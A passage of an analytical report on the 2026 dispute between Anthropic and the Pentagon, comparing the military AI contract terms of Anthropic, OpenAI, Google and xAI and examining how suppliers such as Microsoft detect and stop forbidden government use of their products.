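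If warning other suppliers is worth more to a customer than the cost of replacing this one, the customer benefits from pressing, no matter how unlikely the supplier is to give in. To protect itself, a lab then has to be expensive to replace or likely to win in court, because showing determination won't deter the customer.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Judged by the agreement's share of its revenue, Anthropic barely depended on the Pentagon. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year over two years. Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 revenue, so it must have expected to earn at least $2 billion that year. The agreement therefore accounted for no more than 5% of its annual revenue, and probably much less.

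The sworn statements that executives filed in March, however, indicate that G was larger than the contract's ceiling, because Anthropic's refusal also put its place in a fast-growing market at risk. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Public sector revenue had jumped between December and January to four times its earlier rate. Ramasamy expected it to pass $500 million a year in 2026, and the company projected multiple billions within five years.

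Most of the threatened loss lay elsewhere, among customers who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, gave examples:

- The partner that replaced Claude in a Food and Drug Administration project took away more than $100 million in expected revenue.
- Another customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.
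- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.

That makes about $120 million in lost, paused or reduced business and another $180 million in doubt within ten days of Hegseth's order, still far short of billions. Anthropic was asking for an emergency injunction, so it had good reason to stress the harm, and some of the disrupted negotiations may have ended in sales anyway. The larger estimate is a forecast of what would have happened if the measures had stayed in place, and Lin suspended most of them before it could be tested.

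In these examples, the government's leverage came from threatening companies that dealt with Anthropic. Before February, the Pentagon controlled only its own purchases, but the threats also put Anthropic's sales to other customers at risk. Emerson discussed cutting off the other side's alternatives as a way for a weaker party to restore balance, usually by forming a coalition. Here the stronger party used the tactic, which made the imbalance worse.

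The pressure also reached companies that build on Claude. The design software maker Figma told investors in May that the dispute could hurt its government sales, because Claude powers AI features in products it sells to federal agencies (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)). That risk gives a company reason to consider other models even if it is happy with Claude.

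Lin then struck down the broad measures, which threatened most of the revenue, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion from Pentagon work. A single q is too crude because the broad and narrow penalties had quite different chances of surviving. If both rulings stand, refusing will probably have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not billions. Its leaders could not have known that in February. Their refusal doesn't show whether they valued the two bans very highly or thought the broader threat would fail in court.

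### How fast the Pentagon moved off Claude

Hegseth gave Anthropic six months from 27 February to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

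The Pentagon missed its own six-month deadline for the move. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael said the move was about 90% complete. He added that all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Even so, the Pentagon had replaced most of its use of the only frontier model on its classified networks in little more than half a year.

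It is less clear whether the replacements were as good. Vincent wrote that Michael told reporters Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. Michael had led both the negotiations and the search for replacements, so he had an interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's unclassified platform, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the model to their email, so the remark is weak evidence about the models themselves.

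By Emerson's rule, Anthropic should have had considerable power in February, and it did have some. The Pentagon wanted six more months of service and kept negotiating after the blacklisting. Earlier, it had used Claude for about two years under terms that included both bans. But Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept the bans in a new contract. Though not yet in place, the alternatives were close, and the Pentagon was willing to pay for the transition.

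Michael pointed out that any developer can fall behind, so even a satisfied customer has reason not to rely on a single supplier. A lab should therefore negotiate its limits while it is hard to replace, and expect the customer to reopen the negotiation later.

Anthropic might have kept more bargaining power if its competitors had insisted on the same two bans. But each of them had a reason to sign instead, and competition law may limit how far rivals can agree on terms. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, which would have set common terms through the customer. The labs could then not have undercut one another's limits, but those limits would have been the ones OpenAI had accepted.

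### The law firms that faced executive orders

Trump had used similar pressure in 2025, when he signed executive orders against large law firms associated with his political rivals. The orders restricted lawyers' access to federal buildings and suspended their security clearances. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* describes how the orders threatened clients' own government contracts. Much of the pressure on the firms therefore came from threats to their clients.

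Nine firms settled and four sued, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. The nine avoided sanctions by agreeing to change or scrap diversity programmes, hire lawyers from across the political spectrum and provide nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes the administration favoured, an average of a little over $100 million per firm.

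The four that sued (Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey) all won permanent injunctions and made no such concessions. The government appealed. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit it would drop the appeals, then changed its mind within 24 hours. Three judges heard the combined case on 14 May, according to Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief criticising the orders. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* described a ruling as likely within weeks of the hearing, and a dissent from the panel's one Trump appointee as the department's best hope.

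With hindsight q was low, at least in the lower courts, yet most of the firms still settled. One explanation is that clients can leave much faster than a court can rule, so an order could do serious harm even if the courts later struck it down. Another is that the concessions mattered less to the firms, because free legal work and a revised diversity programme may have seemed minor compared with losing major clients.

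If Emerson is right, firms whose clients rely heavily on government contracts should have been the most likely to settle. Testing this would require each firm's revenue by client, which the count of settlements and lawsuits doesn't include.

The law firms' four victories offer labs only limited reassurance. The president was punishing the firms for the clients and causes they had represented, and every trial judge found that unconstitutional. Anthropic had also refused a contract term for a product the Pentagon used, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that refusal as a lawful reason to exclude the company. A lab that refuses a customer's terms gives the government an argument it lacked against the law firms, so q is probably higher for a lab, at least when the exclusion covers only the customer's own purchases.

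### Whether standards pass from customers to suppliers

These disputes are unusual, and most influence between companies and their customers is quieter. In *Socially responsible corporate customers*, Dai, Liang and Ng (2021) studied ordinary supply chains to see whether corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary social and environmental practices, spreads from customers to suppliers or the other way. The 2019 working-paper version covers 34,117 customer-supplier pairs in 50 countries between 2003 and 2015.

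When a customer's responsibility rating was one standard deviation higher, its suppliers' later performance rose by about 8% in total, but suppliers' ratings had no detectable effect on their customers.

Customers may choose suppliers that are already improving, so the researchers also looked at shareholder votes on responsibility proposals that narrowly passed or failed, where the outcome is close to random. Suppliers of companies where the proposal narrowly passed scored 24% of a standard deviation higher the following year. In another test, which used product safety scandals, a one-standard-deviation increase in the customer's product responsibility rating was associated with a 9.0 to 10.9% increase in the supplier's.

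This counts somewhat against the inside-influence strategy, which relies on a supplier changing its customer. But the study is only indirect evidence about labs and the Pentagon. Its customers were companies, and its ratings do not measure whether a supplier restricted how a customer used its product. It also shows customers raising their suppliers' standards, and a customer that wants looser limits may not lower them in the same way.

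More encouragingly for labs, customers had less influence over suppliers that spent heavily on research and held many patents. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the customer's reliance on investments that the supplier has made for it. Frontier labs are among the most research-intensive suppliers, but if this explanation is right, research protects a supplier only while the customer cannot find a good substitute. By the end of August, the Pentagon had Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on its unclassified platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

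## Which contract terms bind a government customer

OpenAI and Google accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that both still say they have the same red lines against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their contracts rule out those uses only if the law already forbids them or another term does.

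A contract term adds to the law only if it forbids something the law allows. Even then, it is weak if the customer decides what it means or can change the rules it refers to. The lab also needs some way to respond when the customer breaks it.

### A request that the law allows

An analyst at a military command could ask a model to combine location and browsing records that the government bought from data brokers, and to list the Americans who regularly visit a particular mosque and read certain websites. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that US authorities may buy such data and feed it to AI systems. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) don't stop this, though they seem to rule out mass surveillance of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden says that location data, browsing records and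 information about people's health and politics are "available for pennies on the open market" (*OpenAI Quietly Rewrites Pentagon Deal After Surveillance Concern*, San Antonio Observer, 2026).

The example is close to the real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic learned on 27 February that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans, which could include search histories, movements and card payments. Anthropic refused to allow this use.

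The analyst's request would probably have broken Anthropic's terms, because they banned mass surveillance of Americans even when it was legal. Anthropic had also offered to consider exceptions, so the Pentagon would not have been the only judge of what the ban covered. A search for one named American might still have fallen outside a ban on *mass* surveillance.

### OpenAI's wording of 28 February

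OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and many of its own protocols, so these qualifications leave it a lot of discretion.

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's public promise. OpenAI lists as a red line any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids its models to "independently direct" such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract therefore doesn't require human control where those rules don't. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also announced a commitment to human responsibility for the use of force. According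 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, that commitment stayed close to existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's ban.

The analyst could probably have gone ahead under the February text's surveillance clause, which barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The department could argue that almost any programme with a supervisor and some written rules is constrained. Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that the phrase "private information" also left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

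For both disputed uses, then, the February wording mostly repeated limits the Pentagon already had. Repeating them has some value because it gives the lab its own grounds for complaint if the Pentagon breaks them. OpenAI says it also relies on running the models only in the cloud and controlling the safety stack. But Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, asked which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use, and the published excerpts do not answer her question.

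### The amendment of 2 March, phrase by phrase

After a public backlash, Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published two new sentences on 2 March. Under the first, the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, "the Department understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. The new text omits the word "mass", so on paper it covers some searches that Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance might not.

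OpenAI can read **"consistent with applicable laws"** to mean that the ban applies in addition to the law, while the government can read it to mean that the law defines the ban, so any lawful surveillance complies. The laws cited in the sentence (the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA) regulate surveillance of Americans but don't prohibit it entirely. Under the government's reading, the ban would therefore add almost nothing, and the analyst could proceed.

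Critics worry about the word **"intentionally"** because of how intelligence agencies have used it. Section 702 of FISA forbids the government from intentionally targeting Americans, but the National Security Agency still collects many of their messages when they communicate with foreign targets. In 2011 the secret court that oversees this programme approved rules that let the government search the collection using Americans' phone numbers and email addresses. Tillipman thought the amendment was better than the original but that the government "can drive a truck through" this word. The word would matter little if an analyst set out to profile people at a mosque, which is plainly intentional, but it would matter more if the analyst searched the same records for a foreign agent's contacts and ended up with files on a thousand Americans.

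The published text doesn't define **"tracking, surveillance, or monitoring."** Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that "surveillance" in FISA's sense does not include analysing commercial data, and that tracking and monitoring could imply watching someone over time. A government lawyer might therefore argue that a single query about who visited a mosque is none of the three.

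Carson also found it odd that the contract says "the Department understands" instead of simply stating a prohibition. A lawyer could argue that the parties chose the weaker form on purpose, or that the department's understanding has since changed. This objection seems less serious than the others, because a party that has put its understanding in a contract will struggle to persuade a court that it meant something else.

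The phrase **"commercially acquired personal or identifiable information"** is the largest gain, because it names a practice that current law allows. It also counts against the government's reading of "consistent with applicable laws", under which every lawful use complies. Courts try to give every part of a contract some effect, and the mention of purchased data would have little under that reading. The phrase may not cover data without names. A phone's movements can easily identify its owner, which is a good argument for treating them as "identifiable", but the department could contest it.

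The amendment probably forbids the analyst's request if the purpose is to profile Americans. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, thought its surveillance terms looked like a significant improvement. Brian McGrail, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety, called the amendment "definitely a step in the right direction", but warned that intelligence agencies tend to interpret exceptions extremely broadly and that nobody can judge the terms confidently without seeing the whole contract.

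The Pentagon described the change differently. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If officials believe they gave up nothing, they are more likely to interpret the clause as restating the law.

In response to critics, OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the contract excludes the department's intelligence components. This could be a stronger protection than the ban on surveillance, because where an analyst works is easier to establish than what the analyst intended. But OpenAI published only its own description of the exclusion. Carson told NBC News he had reluctantly concluded that the provision "doesn't really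 exist", according to the San Antonio Observer. Even if the provision exists, it may not cover an analyst at an ordinary military command.

### What a lab can do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke its terms, "as with any contract". Tillipman pointed out that contractors usually cannot terminate a government contract over a breach by the government, though a lab may have negotiated broader rights in an "other transaction agreement".

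Suing is a weak substitute. When the government breaks a contract, US courts generally award the contractor money rather than ordering the government to comply, and a lab loses little money when a customer misuses its model. The Americans in the analyst's files have more at stake, but they are not parties to the contract and would probably never find out about the misuse.

Vague wording makes termination even riskier. Suppose a lab believes it has a 70% chance of convincing a court that the Pentagon broke a clause, and would owe $300 million if it stopped work and then lost. Its expected legal cost is 0.3 × $300 million, or $90 million, on top of the revenue it gives up. Clearer wording that raised its chance to 95% would cut the expected legal cost to $15 million. An ambiguous clause can therefore protect the customer even when the lab's interpretation is better.

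After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a lab that blocks requests or withdraws its model over a breach might also give the secretary grounds to designate it a supply chain risk, even if the lab is right about the breach.

### Google's and xAI's terms

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before OpenAI did. In Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), a defence official confirmed an agreement covering classified systems, and xAI had agreed to "all lawful use". xAI has no publicly known restriction of its own in that deal, so only the law and the department's own policies would stand in the analyst's way.

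Google signed its classified deal in April. The public knows its terms mainly from the news site The Information. The Next Web cautioned in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from a single anonymous source. Google later confirmed the deal itself, The Next Web reported.

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the clause that covers both disputed uses. On autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either one "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" often only recommends. Experts told Nolan that the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The final phrase may also apply to both uses, in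 which case the clause does not even discourage mass surveillance as long as people supervise it.

Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in that it explicitly includes target selection and does not depend on what the department's policy requires. It might have been the stronger of the two on weapons if it had used "shall" instead of "should".

Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. It gives up little by agreeing to this, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for such a veto. A more important term, also reported by Tom's Hardware, requires Google to adjust its safety filters on request. If a filter blocked the analyst's request, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter. Bullock reads the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use.

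Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's agreement appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That is probably right for surveillance. But Bullock noted that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and other clauses could undermine its assurances. A Google researcher was more concerned about precedent. He said current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but these terms may become the norm for models that can.

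The comparison below relies on court records for Anthropic, on OpenAI's published excerpts, and on press reports for Google and xAI.

| Question | Anthropic's original terms | OpenAI's amended terms | Google's terms | xAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do they forbid anything lawful? | Yes, both disputed uses | Probably, for deliberate surveillance; hardly anything on weapons | Probably not; they only discourage it | Nothing known |
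| Who interprets them? | Anthropic had a say, through exceptions | Both sides, and a court if they disagree | In practice, mostly the Pentagon | In practice, mostly the Pentagon |
| Who can change them? | Both sides together | Both sides, but the Pentagon writes some of the policies they cite | Both sides, but the Pentagon can have filters adjusted | Both sides, but changes in law alter what they allow |
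| What follows a breach? | Anthropic could withhold new models but not switch off deployed ones | OpenAI says it could terminate | No known remedy | No known remedy |
| May the analyst proceed? | Probably not | Probably not, if profiling Americans is the aim | Probably | Yes, if the law allows it |

### When the customer can rewrite the rules

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Suppose the Pentagon now requires a person to approve each strike by a certain type of drone, and next year drops the requirement. If the contract refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, OpenAI's restriction on that drone ends the same day, without anyone amending the contract.

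OpenAI says later changes in law or policy cannot alter its contract's limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The contract cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by date, but in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance laws appear with the years in which Congress passed them, but that is how lawyers identify a statute, and Congress has amended FISA many times since 1978. Another clause may fix all these rules as they stand today, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing it.

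Even if OpenAI is right, the standard it has fixed is loose. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets guidelines for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A government can also reinterpret a rule without changing its text. For example, the court that oversees FISA surveillance once secretly accepted that the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

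The directive may already be changing. The Pentagon issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and replaced it in 2023. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which requires Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains two other orders that affect labs' contracts.

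A Trump memorandum tells national security agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes this as a ban on vendors disabling models without approval. Such a clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack, because a filter that blocks an analyst's request prevents a use, and updating the filter may count as modifying the system. The memorandum does not change OpenAI's existing agreement, but the Pentagon could demand such a clause when it next negotiates with OpenAI.

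The other order directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), waivers last no more than a year, and agencies must report them to the president's advisers. A lab that often objects to military uses could therefore put its contract at risk even if each objection is reasonable.

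NSPM-11 limits surveillance only when it is "unauthorized or unlawful". An analyst who used legally purchased records with a supervisor's approval would not break that rule.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline for updating the directive was in early September. Three months later, the 2023 version was still the latest publicly known, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The changes could also be small. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the directive's definitions without starting over.

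Still, the department has a growing interest in flexible rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts, and its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027. They need Congress to authorise parts of the plan, but they wrote in November that if it does not, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will cover unmanned systems in general, including many that a person controls remotely, so creating it does not show that the Pentagon will loosen the directive.

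### Limits that Congress could set

The secretary can revise a directive but cannot repeal a statute. A statute would also apply to every supplier's contract at once, because an "all lawful purposes" clause does not cover a use that Congress has forbidden. Even xAI's agreement would become stricter without renegotiation.

Congress had not enacted such limits by early December. The most likely route is the annual defence authorisation bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits. Work on the final bill continued into December.

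According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's text would write the directive's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. People must be able to supervise a weapon system and intervene or shut it down, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The text also flatly prohibits using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

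Much of the language came from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision that aims to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But the committee also supported military AI. It largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave an important testing role to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

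Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a more exact standard, a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can end up approving whatever the machine proposes. A time limit is easier to check than "appropriate" judgement, but five seconds may not be enough to question a target, and a system that must intercept an incoming missile may not be able to wait that long.

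The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals, so it would probably not stop the analyst. Congress is so far closer to legislating on weapons, where the Pentagon already has a policy, than on purchased data, where existing law leaves the wider gap. For now, OpenAI's amendment may be the only term in the Pentagon's current frontier-lab contracts that directly addresses that gap. Its effect depends on whether OpenAI can find out what the analyst is doing.

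## How a supplier detects and stops forbidden use

OpenAI's amended contract probably forbids a military analyst from profiling visitors to a mosque. To enforce that, OpenAI would need to see the analyst's request, recognise it as forbidden, have the right to block it, and be able to do so without disrupting legitimate work. Cloud companies and drug makers have tried to enforce similar limits on governments, with mixed results.

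### Where enforcement breaks down

A supplier needs records of users' requests and the model's answers to see how the model is used. Even then, it may not recognise a forbidden use, because the records often don't show the user's purpose. An analyst could ask the model to tidy a table of phone locations, match it with a second table, and count repeat visits to one address. Each request looks like routine office work, and the same sequence could help find a foreign agent's contacts.

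The contract gives a supplier the right to stop forbidden use, but the supplier's ability to do so depends on how precisely it can intervene. A lab can act on a modest suspicion if it can block one request or suspend one account, but it will hesitate if it can only withdraw the whole model, because the customer's other units may be relying on it for work that nobody objects to.

The supplier stops a forbidden use only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the supplier stops about 41% of forbidden uses (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the contract gives the supplier no right to act, it stops none, however good its monitoring is.

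Secrecy, resale through contractors and installation on the customer's own computers can each interfere with every step.

| Step | Secrecy | Resale through a contractor | Installation on the customer's systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See the use | Only staff with clearances can read the records | The contractor may hold the records and pass on nothing | No records reach the lab unless the customer sends them |
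| Recognise it as forbidden | Reviewers may not know the mission or its legal basis | The lab may see the contractor's software but not the person using it | The lab cannot adjust its filters as it learns what misuse looks like |
| Have the right to act | The lab may be unable to show its evidence to its own lawyers | The lab's contract may be with the contractor, not the agency | The customer already has a working copy |
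| Act without wrecking legitimate work | The lab cannot tell what else depends on the model | Cutting off the contractor may hit all its customers | The lab can only withhold the next version |

Anthropic's classified work had most of these weaknesses. The company worked through Palantir and could not see prompts on Pentagon systems, so it had little way to know whether the Pentagon obeyed Anthropic's ban on surveillance. Anthropic then reportedly asked Palantir about the Maduro operation, which gave Emil Michael a reason to distrust the company. A lab that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask, which can damage the relationship.

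### What OpenAI's design can and cannot catch

OpenAI says the way it deploys its models will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines. The models run only in the cloud, behind a safety stack that OpenAI operates and can update. The stack includes classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as acceptable or suspicious. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

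If the design works as described, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could and can block individual requests. Recognising misuse is harder, because forbidden requests are probably rare. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which ten are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

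In an invented example, OpenAI's classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, so blocking every flagged request would interrupt legitimate work that many times. Having people review each alarm for five minutes would take about 84 hours a day, or ten to eleven full-time reviewers with clearances. A classifier with a tenth as many false alarms would require only one or two reviewers, but it would probably miss more forbidden requests. Any lab that monitors a large customer faces this trade-off, and a customer that complains about interruptions will push the lab towards fewer alarms.

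OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. That is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but it is weaker for one that stays connected, since a model in a distant data centre could pick the targets and send them to the drone. OpenAI might be able to see the list of targets in its records, but not whether an officer checked it before anyone fired.

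Outsiders can read the published clauses and hold OpenAI to its description of the design, but they cannot check what the classifiers look for, how many alarms anyone reviews, or how many cleared researchers there are. They also cannot tell whether those researchers may report a problem to executives who lack clearances. An employee who discovered a classified misuse could not lawfully describe it in public. OpenAI could still give outsiders some evidence without revealing any missions, for example by publishing how many requests it blocks or by letting a cleared auditor plant forbidden requests to see whether the system catches them.

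### Microsoft and the Israeli military's phone recordings

Microsoft went through all four steps with a military customer in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents. Microsoft's engineers had built the unit a separate area within Azure. By July, the company's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

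Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had already looked for breaches that spring and found none. In its May statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run by other companies. Microsoft did not name the firm or release the firm's report, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

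The disputed recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, so those blind spots don't explain why the first review missed them. Microsoft also had some warning, because the Associated Press had reported before the May statement that the Israeli military was using Azure to compile mass surveillance data, and that internal Microsoft records tied several subscriptions to Unit 8200 (the story appears in SecurityWeek).

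After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. The investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith's message to staff on 25 September, thanked the Guardian and said the newspaper's outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

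Billing records and emails can reveal a suspicious pattern even when a supplier never reads the customer's content. But Microsoft looked at them closely only after journalists told it what to look for. Some of its employees may have known sooner. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files. The source said it was "pretty clear" what these were. Microsoft says it was not aware of the surveillance.

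Later reporting suggests that what the local office knew did not reach headquarters. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* cites people familiar with the internal investigation, who said it examined "conflicting loyalties" among employees in Tel Aviv. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face a milder version of this conflict, since they are meant both to help military users and to notice when those users break the rules.

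### What Microsoft switched off, and what followed

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services, and continued the rest of its business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. It had the legal right to do this because the ministry was buying on standard commercial terms, and it could disable some services without disabling others because each subscription was separate. Microsoft has not published a full list of what it disabled. In May 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking it to release its findings.

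Unit 8200 seems to have moved its data during the fifty days between the Guardian's report and the shutdown. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a later Guardian report that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after the first was published, possibly for Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data beforehand and lost no operational capability. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but their account fits the reported transfer.

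Microsoft therefore ended its own role in storing the data but probably did not stop the surveillance. It could have cut the unit off without notice, but it would have risked acting on wrong facts or destroying records that the army needed for lawful purposes. A lab that hosts a model is better placed to stop forbidden use, because a customer that loses access can't move the model to another cloud as it could an archive, and has to do without the model's capabilities until it finds a substitute.

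Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), promises stricter reviews before the company signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and a channel for anonymous concerns. These changes address Microsoft's failure to notice forbidden use more than its failure to stop it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined what the military data contained.

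Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer but did less work for it. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office was leaving after the investigation, along with several managers. By then, military computing units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew the ministry's contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

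Microsoft's decision is only part of the reason. As Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) explains, the company lost the government's main cloud tender in 2021, and ministries have been moving to the winners ever since. Still, Berger warned that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about Anthropic's control over Claude. A supplier needs that control to stop misuse, but the customer sees it as a risk to its operations.

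### Google's terms under Project Nimbus

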